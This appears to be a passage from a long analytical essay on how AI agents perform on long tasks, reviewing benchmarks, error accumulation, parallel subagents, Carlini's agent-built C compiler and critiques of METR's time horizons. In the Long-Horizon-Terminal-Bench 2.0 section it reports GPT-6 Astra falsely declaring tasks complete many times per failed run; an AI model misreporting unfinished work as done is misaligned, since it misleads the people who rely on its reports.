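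Even so, a falling failure rate doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. The horizon data record whether each run passed, not when it went wrong, so the curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones. Suppose an agent has a half-life of eight hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Its failure rate is constant within each group, but the pooled rate falls. In the pooled results, 42% of runs fail in the first hour, 23% of the remainder fail in the second, and only about 8% fail per hour between the fourth and eighth hours. By then, nearly all the surviving runs are on tasks with the eight-hour half-life.

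Dependencies could therefore raise the hazard rate within every task even while the rate pooled across tasks fell. Hamilton's result rules out a single constant rate for all tasks but is consistent with the dependence view.

### Models that see their own mistakes

Testing whether the error rate rises within a run requires measuring accuracy at individual steps. Sinha and colleagues did this with their running-sum task, which gives the model the plan and all the numbers it needs. Accuracy fell over the turns, and they wanted to know whether the cause was the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it. So they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of these wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model changed the previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong, so an inherited error didn't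 itself count against the model.

When the history contained no errors, the smaller models were still less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length alone reduced their accuracy somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy fell for all of these models, including the largest. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suspect that a model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will continue a text full of errors with more errors.

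The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because these models don't see their earlier reasoning and, judging by what they write, don't look back at their earlier answers. Deleting older turns also helped the models that don't reason. Asking models to check their previous totals did not reliably help, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

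Self-conditioning also has limited relevance to the dispute, because it begins only after the first mistake. If one mistake ruins a task, further mistakes can't reduce the chance of success. The effect matters in work that allows recovery, such as debugging, where a model might otherwise correct its first mistake. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning. This is weak evidence, because they also counted agents that merely repeated an unsuccessful action, which could have other causes.

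The running sum does show that length can defeat a model on a task that requires no taste, expertise or planning.

### Wider tasks and deeper tasks

A more direct approach is to lengthen a task in two separate ways, by adding unrelated work and by adding steps that depend on each other. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, HORIZON, that uses both. They define a task's intrinsic horizon as the fewest actions an ideal agent would need to complete it, such as eight for finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200. Compositional depth is the number of nested subgoals or decision points, so a plain sequence has a depth of 1.

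Breadth extension combines separate tasks into one. The combined task's intrinsic horizon is the sum of the original tasks' horizons, plus some extra actions to switch between them and check that one hasn't disturbed another. Depth extension inserts necessary steps into an existing task, such as a permission check before changing a file. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and a pair of simulated robot arms.

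Success fell in all four domains, gradually at first and then sharply. It collapsed soonest on the websites and fell steeply for the robot arms, the two domains Wang and colleagues consider better suited to breadth extension. It held up longer on operating systems and databases, which they consider better suited to depth extension. At face value, adding independent work reduced success more than adding dependent steps did, the opposite of what the dependence view predicts.

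The comparison doesn't strongly support that conclusion, because the researchers used each method mainly in different domains. A robot may be harder to control than a database. The levels aren't equivalent across domains either, since level 4 can mean four unrelated tasks in one and a few extra checks in another. For the websites and operating systems, the researchers also started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had just solved. Some of those successes were probably lucky, which would exaggerate the later decline.

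The robot results are still hard to explain by multiplying the success rates of single subtasks. GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest level to 41%, 26% and 7% at the next three. If the levels contain one, two, three and four subtasks, multiplying would give 86%, 79% and 74%. One failed run suggests that the subtasks affect each other. The model told an arm to pick up a cube, then told the same arm to pick up a second cube without putting down the first. Both subtasks needed the same gripper, which a list of subtasks wouldn't show. The model also had to write its whole plan in advance, so it couldn't see the problem and correct it.

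*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) makes a closer comparison within a single domain, a text simulation of household chores, using six models that choose an agent's next action. Some chores require putting two objects in a given place, in either order. Others require heating, cooling or cleaning an object before putting it somewhere. Both kinds have two subgoals, but all six models did worse when order mattered. One model completed 71% of the two-object chores and at most 19% of each type with a fixed order. The models tended to attempt the easier subgoal first, for instance by delivering a mug without heating it.

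This is better evidence that dependence adds difficulty, though the steps still differ. Heating a mug requires finding and operating a microwave, which may be harder than fetching a second object. To separate the effect of dependence from the difficulty of the step itself, the researchers would need to know how often the models can heat a mug when that is the whole chore.

### Workflows that grow

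*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) extends the question to much larger tasks. Its 1,050 generated tasks are set in seven simulated businesses, including finance, logistics and manufacturing. Each task consists of pieces of work, some of which need the results of others, and a correction halfway through may invalidate work the agent has already done. A task's size is the number of tokens in the tool calls and results of a successful reference run, which ranges from 64,000 to about a million.

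Five models attempted every task. On average they met 90% of a task's local goals in the smallest size band and 47% in the largest. The best model, Grok 4.6, completed 90% of the smallest tasks in full and 52% of the largest. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of full completion fell from 51% to 2%.

The decline in full completions is expected because larger tasks have more goals to miss. On the largest finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol still met 86% of the goals but did not complete any task in full.

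The fall in the share of local goals met is more informative. In a bundle, such as the thousand mathematics problems, the average share would stay the same however many goals there were. In a chain, it can fall as the number of goals grows, because one failure can block everything after it. With a 99% chance of success at each link, an agent would complete on average 95% of a ten-link chain and 63% of a hundred-link chain. The results are therefore incompatible with a simple bundle, but a chain with a constant hazard rate could produce a similar fall.

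Apart from blocked goals, another cause was that many agents stopped early. In the largest size band, 54% of the runs that ended in an unsuccessful final answer had met less than a quarter of their goals and used less than half of their permitted tool calls, compared with 2% in the smallest band. This fits the idea that models manage long work badly. Missing expertise is a less likely cause, because the agents had written procedures for the work and ready-made scripts for some of it.

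The benchmark also gives a rough measure of how much harder a step becomes when it depends on a distant result. When an agent's context grows too long, the system replaces older text with a summary. When agents needed an earlier result, the environment accepted their work on the first check 85% of the time if they still had the original text and 77% if they did not. After further attempts the gap shrank to two percentage points, because agents could look the result up again. *MemoryArena* (2026), which spreads linked subtasks over several sessions, also reports that success declines at later subtasks. In its web searches, success declined more slowly for agents that could retrieve earlier information than for those that relied on a long context.

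Lost information therefore seems to be a real but modest handicap for agents that keep working. It can't by itself explain a fall from 90% to 47%. But Liu and colleagues increased the amount of work and the number of dependencies together, so we can't tell from their results how much of the fall each caused.

### Running out of time

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for subtasks, so its scores show how far an agent gets before it fails. It tested 17 models on 46 tasks, such as reproducing a published experiment or repairing a faulty program for analysing climate data. A program scores each run from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.95 counts as a success. The best model, Grok 4.5, succeeded on 28% of the tasks, and the average model succeeded on 6%. Yet 63% of all runs scored between 0.05 and 0.95, and a pass-or-fail test would have recorded these as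 failures.

The agents had 90 minutes per task, and 79% of the unsuccessful runs ended because time ran out. Most of these runs were far from finished. In another 19%, the agent stopped early, sometimes with most of the work done. Seven models abandoned the same legal task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left.

Besides multiplied errors and dependencies, a time limit makes long tasks harder than their steps, because an agent can do every step correctly and still fail by being too slow. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. It added 31 tasks, extended the limit to three hours and scored each run every 30 minutes. Of all the successes, 42% came after the first hour. Tencent's hy4 typically solved a task in 58 steps, fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol, but each step took more than two minutes, so it completed fewer than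 80 steps in three hours. Its failures therefore depend partly on the speed of the computers that run it.

The half-hourly scores also test for one form of dependence, in which later work destroys earlier work. Li and colleagues found that only 65 of 1,145 runs ended more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes. Most of these were on games and puzzles, where a bad move can't be taken back. Agents that failed usually kept making progress, but too slowly.

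GPT-6 Astra did best, solving 37 of the 77 tasks, typically in only 24 minutes each. It was much worse at judging when it had finished. It typically first declared a task complete after seven minutes, and it made an average of 24 such declarations in each unsuccessful run. Each time, the benchmark rejected the claim and let it continue. In ordinary use there may be nobody to check, and the agent would then hand over unfinished work. A test of single steps would hardly reveal this weakness, because a single step leaves much less to overlook.

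Neither version of the benchmark gives the subtasks to a fresh agent one at a time, so there are no single-step success rates to multiply.

### The same steps alone and in a chain

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) compares long tasks with their steps taken singly. Agents send requests to simulated business software, for example to renew an expired password token and fetch a meter reading. The benchmark has 11 environments, each with a chain of 20 subtasks. An agent can do a single subtask, or start at the beginning of the chain and work towards a later goal.

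The 19 models passed 93% of the single subtasks. Multiplying each model's pass rates in each environment gives a predicted completion rate of 41% for chains of 20 subtasks, but the models completed 74%. For chains of two, the predicted and actual rates were both 84%. These figures exclude two environments in which no model completed the full chain, possibly because the instructions omitted something that the scoring program checked. With those environments included, the models completed 61% of the full chains.

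So the long chains were much easier than multiplying the subtasks' success rates would predict, and Wan and colleagues reject the idea that independent errors accumulate. But they also identify a flaw in the comparison. The scoring program checks only the final result and the few earlier results it depends on. Successful runs typically made 14 requests, fewer than one per subtask, so the agents were evidently skipping work. A success rate per subtask that gives 41% over 20 subtasks would give 73% over seven, so multiplication would fit well if the chains really required only about seven subtasks each.

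Clustered errors probably explain some of the gap too. In 169 of the 219 failed runs, the agent did everything right in the software but reported the answer incorrectly, and 167 of those runs came from two environments. This resembles GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on METR's tasks. Agents failed at a particular step that they usually got wrong, rather than at random points along the chain, and a longer chain is more likely to include such a step.

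### A test with matched steps

An experiment comparing independent and dependent versions of the same steps would settle the dispute. Suppose there are 20 subtasks, each of which takes a number and a file and produces another number. In the independent version, the instructions supply all 20 starting numbers. In the dependent version, they supply only the first, and the agent must use its result from each subtask as the starting number for the next. A third group of agents does each subtask in a separate, fresh session with the correct starting number. Every subtask must count towards the score, so that no agent can skip any, and the time limit must be generous.

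| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Both 20-step versions match the multiplied single-step rates | Multiplication is enough |
| The independent version falls below the multiplied rates | Length does harm even without dependencies |
| The dependent version falls below the independent one | Dependence adds difficulty of its own |

Clustered errors could still raise either version's success rate above the product of the subtasks' separate success rates, so the comparison between the two versions matters most. The experimenters could also vary how far back the agent has to look for a number, to see whether distance matters. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 36% to 26% would take around 330 runs of each version, spread over many different sets of subtasks, since repeated runs on the same few sets mostly measure how hard those sets are.

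This design covers dependencies in which a step needs an earlier result, but not the kind in the online shop, where nobody could have specified the third round of debugging until the second was over. To test that kind, the experimenters could save the state of the work at the start of each round, give each saved state to a fresh agent with the previous worker's notes, and multiply the success rates. If agents working alone from start to finish succeeded less often than this product, the whole job would be harder than its rounds done separately. The previous worker would have to write the notes at the time, because notes written afterwards would include exactly the facts that turned out to matter.

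## How much long work can be divided among parallel agents

Dependencies between steps also limit how much time a company can save by putting many agents on one job. Coding agents can now start helpers of their own, called subagents, and run them at the same time. People use the word "parallel" for three different arrangements:

- **Independent pieces.** Each worker takes a separate piece, such as one of the thousand mathematics problems. Ten workers finish about ten times sooner, and the total work stays the same.
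- **One connected task.** The workers share a job whose parts must fit together, such as a large program. They save time only if working side by side gains more than planning, briefing and assembly cost.
- **Repeated attempts.** Each worker tries the whole task, and somebody keeps the best result. This multiplies the total work but raises the chance that one attempt succeeds.

### Amdahl's law and Brooks's objection

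In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that the serial part of a job limits the gain from adding processors. If *n* workers can share a fraction *p* of the work, the job gets faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + \frac{p}{n}}.$$

Suppose a ten-hour job has four hours of serial work and six hours that workers can divide evenly. Ten workers would finish in 4 + 6/10 = 4.6 hours, about 2.2 times as fast as one worker. A hundred workers would save only about another 32 minutes, and no number of workers could finish in less than four hours.

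The computer scientist John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. If the serial part stays at four hours, ten workers could spend the other six hours of a ten-hour day on 60 hours of divisible work, completing 64 hours of work instead of ten. But the critical path would stay the same, so by METR's definition the extra work is more like a bigger bundle than a longer task.

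Amdahl's law leaves out the time spent on coordination, the subject of Frederick Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, pointed out that newcomers to a project have to learn it, usually from somebody who would otherwise be working on it. He also pointed out that people whose work is connected have to talk to each other. A group of *n* workers contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten workers form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

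Suppose every pair of workers on the ten-hour job needs one six-minute conversation, and different pairs can talk at the same time. Each worker then spends 0.1 × (*n* − 1) hours talking:

| Workers | Hours by Amdahl's law | Hours with conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 4.75 | 5.45 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| 50 | 4.1 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 14.0 |

Eight workers now finish the job fastest, and a hundred take longer than one. Ten workers finish in 5.5 hours, but together they spend nine hours of labour talking to each other, almost as much as the job itself requires.

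Some of this overhead shrinks when the workers are cheap copies of one model. A copy starts within seconds, needs no general training and costs nothing while it waits. All the copies can read the same written plan, so not every pair has to communicate. But a new copy has only the project information in its instructions and files, and every page it reads adds to the cost of running it. Copies of one model also tend to have the same weaknesses, so a second copy may miss the same errors as the first.

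Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for the best team size by having between 1 and 32 agents build each of eight web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents, while total tokens kept rising as the team grew. This is weak evidence that eight is the best size, because adding an idle agent would also lower tokens per agent, and the measure doesn't account for the program's quality or how long it took to build. Wu and colleagues also tested a team based on Brooks's "surgical team", in which specialists work under one coordinator and rarely talk to each other directly. Its quality and token use were similar to those of other team designs, but it took longer.

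### Keeping the best of many attempts

Repeated attempts need no coordination. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If attempts were independent, an agent that succeeds half the time would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in six attempts. But GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third. If it had a 50% chance on each of the rest, keeping the best of six attempts would raise its overall success rate from 50% to only 66%. Somebody must also be able to recognise the best attempt, which is easy when a program scores each one and hard when the only tests are hidden.

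RE-Bench, the set of eight-hour research problems in METR's suite, suits repeated attempts because each attempt is scored and the best can be kept. In the 2024 study that introduced it, Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues gave human experts and agents the same total hours on each problem and counted the best result. Agents could split their hours into many short attempts, such as 16 half-hour attempts in eight hours. With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

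A good result from 16 half-hour attempts isn't evidence that an agent can work productively for eight hours, because each attempt starts from scratch. People could use their later hours to build on what they learned in the earlier ones. The models in that study are now very old, but METR's 2026 work on the training speedrun found a similar pattern: newer models were better value than people on small budgets and worse value on large ones.

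Kwa and colleagues calculated METR's time horizons from the average of about eight runs per task, not the best run, so one lucky success raised an agent's success rate on a task by only about an eighth. Keeping the best of eight runs would give the same agent a longer horizon.

### Teams on divisible and sequential work

Teams of agents that share a task are harder to judge because they usually use more computation than a single agent and may do better for that reason alone. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) therefore gave single agents and four kinds of team the same total computing budget, and tested nine models on six benchmarks.

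On financial analysis, teams under a lead agent raised the average score from 35% to 63%. One agent could look into regulation and news, another into company filings and a third into the effects on the business, and the lead agent then combined their findings. On PlanCraft, which requires making objects in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than the single agents, scoring between 17% and 35% compared with 57%.

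The logs include an example of a team dividing work that one agent could do alone. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. The team had one agent research the recipe, another check what materials were available and a third make the wall. Looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the materials, so only the third agent was needed.

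Across all the benchmarks, teams lowered the average score by 0.3%, but this average isn't very informative because the results ranged from −70% to +81%. Because the budgets were equal, each member of a team got a smaller share, and messages used up part of it. The results therefore show that dividing sequential work wastes a fixed budget, but a team with a larger budget might do better. PlanCraft also tests sequential work but hardly long work, since making the wall took three steps.

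How well a team does also depends on where the work is cut. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, score a division *P* of a job by adding two costs:

$$T(P) = W(P) + \alpha\, C(P)$$

*W* is the time along the critical path, including the time jobs spend waiting for an agent that is busy with other jobs. *C* is the overhead of passing information between agents whose jobs are connected, and *α* sets its weight. Dividing the work into smaller jobs tends to lower *W* and raise *C*. As a rough rule, giving a job to another agent is worthwhile only if the job takes longer to do than to explain.

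The Co-Coder system first maps which files of a planned program will use which others. It assigns closely connected files to the same agent, separately handles the files that almost all the others use, and starts each file as soon as the files it depends on are ready. On 18 projects based on real software libraries, Co-Coder was 2.1 times as fast as a single agent, cost 35% less and passed more tests. A simpler system that divided the work file by file was only 1.56 times as fast as the single agent and cost 60% more. Anthropic's Claude Code, using its team feature, was the fastest but wrote worse code than the single agent.

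Yang and colleagues show that a good split can save time and money. But the programs were small, about 2,400 lines on average. The instructions also included diagrams of each program's parts and how they interact, so much of the split was already provided, as when a task writer supplies a theorem together with its lemmas.

### Coding agents with subagents

Coding agents usually have to find their own split. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had OpenAI's Codex build whole programs, either alone or with permission to start up to 20 subagents at once. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks. NL2Repo supplies a written description of the program, while ProgramBench also supplies a working copy that the agent can run but whose code it can't read. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the average results were:

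| Benchmark | Set-up | Hidden tests passed | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo | One agent | 67.7% | 27 minutes | $3.02 |
| NL2Repo | With subagents | 70.6% | 19 minutes | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench | One agent | 76.2% | 39 minutes | $5.69 |
| ProgramBench | With subagents | 77.4% | 40 minutes | $18.32 |

The main agent typically started between seven and ten subagents, but on ProgramBench they saved no time. This may be partly because the parts had to be joined. NL2Repo tests each part of a program separately, so parts written in parallel soon began to pass. After five minutes, the runs with subagents had passed 47% of the tests, compared with 17% for the single agent. ProgramBench runs the whole program, which can't work without the file that connects the parts. The main agent wrote that file after about nine minutes when working alone and after nearly twelve with subagents.

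The subagents added 1.2 points for more than three times the cost. Repeated attempts might have been a better use of the money. Two runs of the same set-up on the same ProgramBench task differed by about seven points on average, so always keeping the better one would add about 3.5 points for twice the cost, if somebody could tell which was better.

Subagents helped more on 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 8.8 points on average, but dividing the work wasn't the only reason. Lyu and colleagues also gave a single agent one extra sentence, telling it to try out the working copy thoroughly before writing any code. That raised its average score by 6.7 points and its cost by 50%, whereas subagents raised the cost by 275%. A few large gains account for much of the 6.7-point average, since the sentence added only 1.3 points on the median task, compared with 4.9 for subagents.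 Still, subagents seem to have helped partly because a single agent stopped checking too soon. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which works longer before it stops, the gain from subagents on the same tasks shrank to 2.8 points.

Subagents also have the advantage of starting with an empty conversation, but a single agent can have it too. In very long runs on three of the hard tasks, Lyu and colleagues cleared a single agent's conversation every three hours and let it continue from its own code. In every comparison, it made faster early progress than an agent that kept its old conversation. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea without parallel work. One agent sets a subtask, another does it with a fresh conversation, and a third checks the result before the first decides what comes next. On WeaveBench, a benchmark of long computer tasks, this raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's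 success rate from 52% to 81%. A system with several agents can therefore beat a single agent even if only one of them works at a time.

Parallel teams clearly won one of the very long comparisons, scoring higher than a single agent that had spent the same amount. The task was to rebuild delta, a program that displays the differences between files. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the single agent put all 7,728 lines of its code in one file, while the team divided its code into 22 files. The team did worse on another task, rebuilding a compiler for the Solidity language. With only three tasks, the comparisons show that a team can be worth the money on a long job, but not how often it is.

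Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, compared Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code with subagents switched on and off. Using subagents increased token use by a factor of 1.4 to 3.3 and made the average run slower in 14 of 15 combinations of product and benchmark. The clearest gains were on LoopsBench, the benchmark with the longest tasks, where Claude Code solved six of 28 tasks with subagents and two without them. On short bug repairs, subagents reduced Claude Code's success rate from 83% to 59%.

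Dividing work among subagents failed in some of the logged runs. In one, Kimi Code's main agent divided 22 commands of a program among 20 subagents and waited for all of them to finish. It had allowed them two hours, but the whole run lasted only 40 minutes. Two subagents reported back in time, the main agent never tested the combined program, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests. In another run, 17 subagents studied how a program behaved while no agent wrote any code. The main agent ran out of time before it had produced anything that worked, so the parallel research did not shorten the critical path.

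Parallel agents also interfere with each other. Li and colleagues counted 804 coordination failures, and in about a quarter of them several agents had changed the same or related files at once. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) reproduced this problem in scripted tests where up to 32 agents rewrote one file. The number of conflicts was always one less than the number of agents. Warnings didn't help, because they arrived after the edits, but planning the order of work in advance prevented every conflict. This planning presumably makes the agents take turns, so that part of the job becomes serial again.

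In the successful runs, the work was divided more cleanly. In one, eight subagents prepared supporting files and checks while Kimi Code's main agent wrote the central algorithm of a program that extracts text from web pages. The run finished in just under eight minutes, compared with more than twelve for a single agent, and both versions of the program passed every test.

### A C compiler written by 16 agents

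All these programs are small compared with the C compiler that Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in February 2026 in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write this one from scratch, and they produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. The finished compiler can compile Linux for three types of processor.

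No agent was in charge. Each chose what looked like the next obvious problem and claimed it by writing a file, so the others would choose something else. This worked well as long as the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could fix a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite, and worked on getting it to compile.

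Dividing the work stopped helping when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one. The kernel consists of many files, but when it failed to run, the agents couldn't tell which file the compiler had got wrong, so they had no way to look for different bugs.

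Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. He wrote a test program that used GCC to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler to compile the rest. If the kernel failed, the fault was in the new compiler's share, and the agent could switch more files to GCC to narrow it down. Each agent now tested different files, so the agents found different bugs. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

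A person devised the new split, and it required a compiler that could already do the whole job. A team building something without an existing equivalent would have nothing to compare against. Even with good tests, the agents' work didn't stay separate. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini added automatic checks to stop agents from submitting changes that broke existing features.

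The result was impressive, but the compiler still relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and the programs it produces run slowly. According to Willison (2026), the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner argued that AI now automates the writing of software, which makes design more important. The kernel episode supports this, since the agents could fix the bugs but needed Carlini's design before they could work on different ones.

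### When a team finds a good split

Suppose a task took a skilled person 200 hours, and a team of agents does it in a day by dividing it cleverly. One could say that the task was never long, since the split shows that most of the work could run in parallel, and perhaps no agent had to keep track of more than a few hours of it. As with the thousand mathematics problems, the team's success would then be no evidence that any one agent could do long work that can't be divided.

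One could also say that the system can now do long tasks. The person had the same instructions and could have looked for a way to divide the work too. Finding one may have been the hardest part, and a customer who wants a compiler doesn't care how many agents wrote it.

The choice between these answers should depend on who worked out how to divide the task. If the agents did so from the same instructions the person was given, they did the whole task, including the part that made the rest easy. If the evaluator divided it for them, as Carlini did for the kernel and the prompt did for MAKER, they have shown only that they can do the pieces.

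A chart that shows a team of agents alongside single agents should still label the team's result. METR times one person working alone, and a team of people might also have finished the 200 hours of work in a few days. Comparing the team of agents with *n* people working for time *t*, as Ngo suggested, would be fairer, but timing human teams would cost even more than timing individuals.

Evaluators can more easily report how the team worked. They should give the number of agents, both in total and the most running at once, along with the total cost and elapsed time. The cost should include failed attempts and the main agent's own work. If evaluators kept the best of several attempts, they should say how many there were and how they chose. On ProgramBench, subagents scored slightly higher than a single agent, but they cost three times as much and were no faster, which test scores alone would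 not show.

Reports should also say who divided the work, and include results from a single agent with the same budget. Carlini reports the number of agents, the time, and the cost of just under $20,000. But nobody gave one copy of Claude the same budget and as much time as it needed, so we don't know how much time the other 15 copies saved, or whether one could have built the compiler alone.

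## Whether self-contained tasks stand in for work as people do it

Carlini's agents worked toward one goal throughout, had tests that showed whether a change had worked, and had no customers or colleagues to consult. METR's tasks are also self-contained, since a newcomer can do them from the instructions and files supplied. Critics of the time horizon argue that few long jobs are self-contained, and that jobs are often long because of the things METR leaves out.

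### What a self-contained task leaves out

Lee points out that tasks in real workplaces are often connected to other tasks and require dealing with other people. The goal may be unclear at first and change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the finished work is good.

In the online shop example, this could stretch the five-hour repair to three weeks, with hardly any more programming. The engineer there had a copy of the code and a program that counted the errors. An employee of a real shop would also have to ask finance which customers had already received refunds. The payment company might take days to answer a question, and the team that runs the stock-keeping program might object to a change in how the shop locks its records. Halfway through, marketing could drop discount codes, which would make the third round of debugging pointless.

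The critics' case is strongest for the longest tasks. A ten-minute job seldom needs approval or has its goal change partway through, but a job of several months usually involves both. Self-contained tasks may therefore represent ten-minute work fairly well and three-month work badly, in which case longer time horizons overstate what AI can do in real work by more. Lee expects the gap between the abilities evaluators can measure and the ones people care about to widen. He thinks this is partly because we struggle to judge human workers in the same situations.

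Thomas Kwa concedes much of this in METR's note on the limits of the method, where he points out that every task in the suite is self-contained, whereas most months-long work requires collaboration. He says a three-year horizon could mean either that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project, given the same feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job with no feedback. A person who meets a manager once a week has about 150 chances to be corrected in three years, so the two readings differ greatly. Kwa says there is no right answer about which one applies, because none of METR's tasks involves a back-and-forth with a person.

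Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that we can learn almost nothing from METR's results about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He starts from five differences between METR's tasks and real work that Kwa and colleagues listed themselves. A program scores every task, which rules out much open-ended work, and no task involves other autonomous agents. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource or punish a single mistake. The environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it.

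Witkin adds that models may have seen some of the answers. He matched 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the 2025 suite to published ratings of this risk. Of these, eleven had public solutions and another ten had public tasks without public solutions. A model can memorise a published puzzle, but not what employees know about a company's private project and never wrote down.

New, unpublished tasks would solve only part of this problem. AI companies train their models on many exercises that a program can score, so any automatically scored test resembles that training. Kwa thinks that to avoid overstating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic exercises than the companies do, which he considers hard.

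### Scoring tasks for messiness

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure some of these differences in their 2025 paper. They gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point for each of 16 features that tend to make real work harder:

- Six describe the surroundings. They change on their own, a resource is limited, the worker can't easily start again, some mistakes are irreversible, an opponent exploits weak play, or several processes need attention in real time.
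- Four concern the result. The scoring isn't purely automatic, the instructions don't spell it out, the worker has no ready-made way to check the work, or the solution must also handle cases that nobody mentioned.
- The rest are that the task comes from real life, presents a new kind of situation, requires a search for information, makes it hard to tell what a different choice would have led to, or requires the worker to modify or to improve itself.

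The average task scored 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower than the task's length alone would predict, so a task five points messier than another of equal length would have a success rate about 40 percentage points lower. But models improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half.

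Witkin instead emphasises the level of success, which was no higher than 30% for any model on the messier half of the tasks. He says this should arguably have been METR's main result, because those tasks are the most realistic. The figure is now old, since the best model in that study had a time horizon of about an hour. It also reflects task length as well as messiness, because a model will do badly on any group of tasks that contains enough long ones.

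But even the messier half of the tasks was tidy compared with most jobs. The similar trends are reassuring about tasks that score 6 but weak evidence about a research paper that would score 12. The 16 features also don't directly cover months of experience with a project, or a manager who changes the goal halfway through.

### The tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand over

AI companies have another kind of evidence, because their researchers give agents real work every day. OpenAI has published estimated success rates for its own research tasks in March and October 2026. The first two rows below are its figures. The last two are rough estimates from putting those figures into METR's formula, treating the tasks as three and six hours long.

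| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months. The 80% figures are less reliable because they are for tasks much shorter than any in the two groups. Still, the same data can support a claim of rapid or slow progress, depending on the success rate we choose.

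One possible reason is that some failures have little to do with length. An agent can fail a ten-minute job as easily as a six-hour one if the instructions are ambiguous or a tool is broken. If more than one in five of the jobs researchers handed over were impossible, no agent could reach 80% on tasks of any length. METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite, but they are part of ordinary office work.

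Success rates also varied with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader groups from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. In both sets of figures, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is larger than the 11 points between the two length groups in October, though some kinds of work may tend to involve longer tasks.

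### How a job becomes a task

METR chooses its tasks and sets their lengths before it tests an agent on them. At OpenAI, the tasks are pieces of work that researchers decided to give to an agent, and the time each would take a human is estimated rather than measured.

Suppose a researcher with a two-day experiment to run asks agents to prepare the data, launch the training runs, watch them and draw the charts, but personally chooses the experiment and interprets the results. The records would show four short tasks and no two-day one. If the agents do well, the researcher may delegate the whole of the next experiment, and the success rate on long tasks could fall even though the agents had improved. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, a Russian news report on the figures, mentions OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they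 delegate as the models improved.

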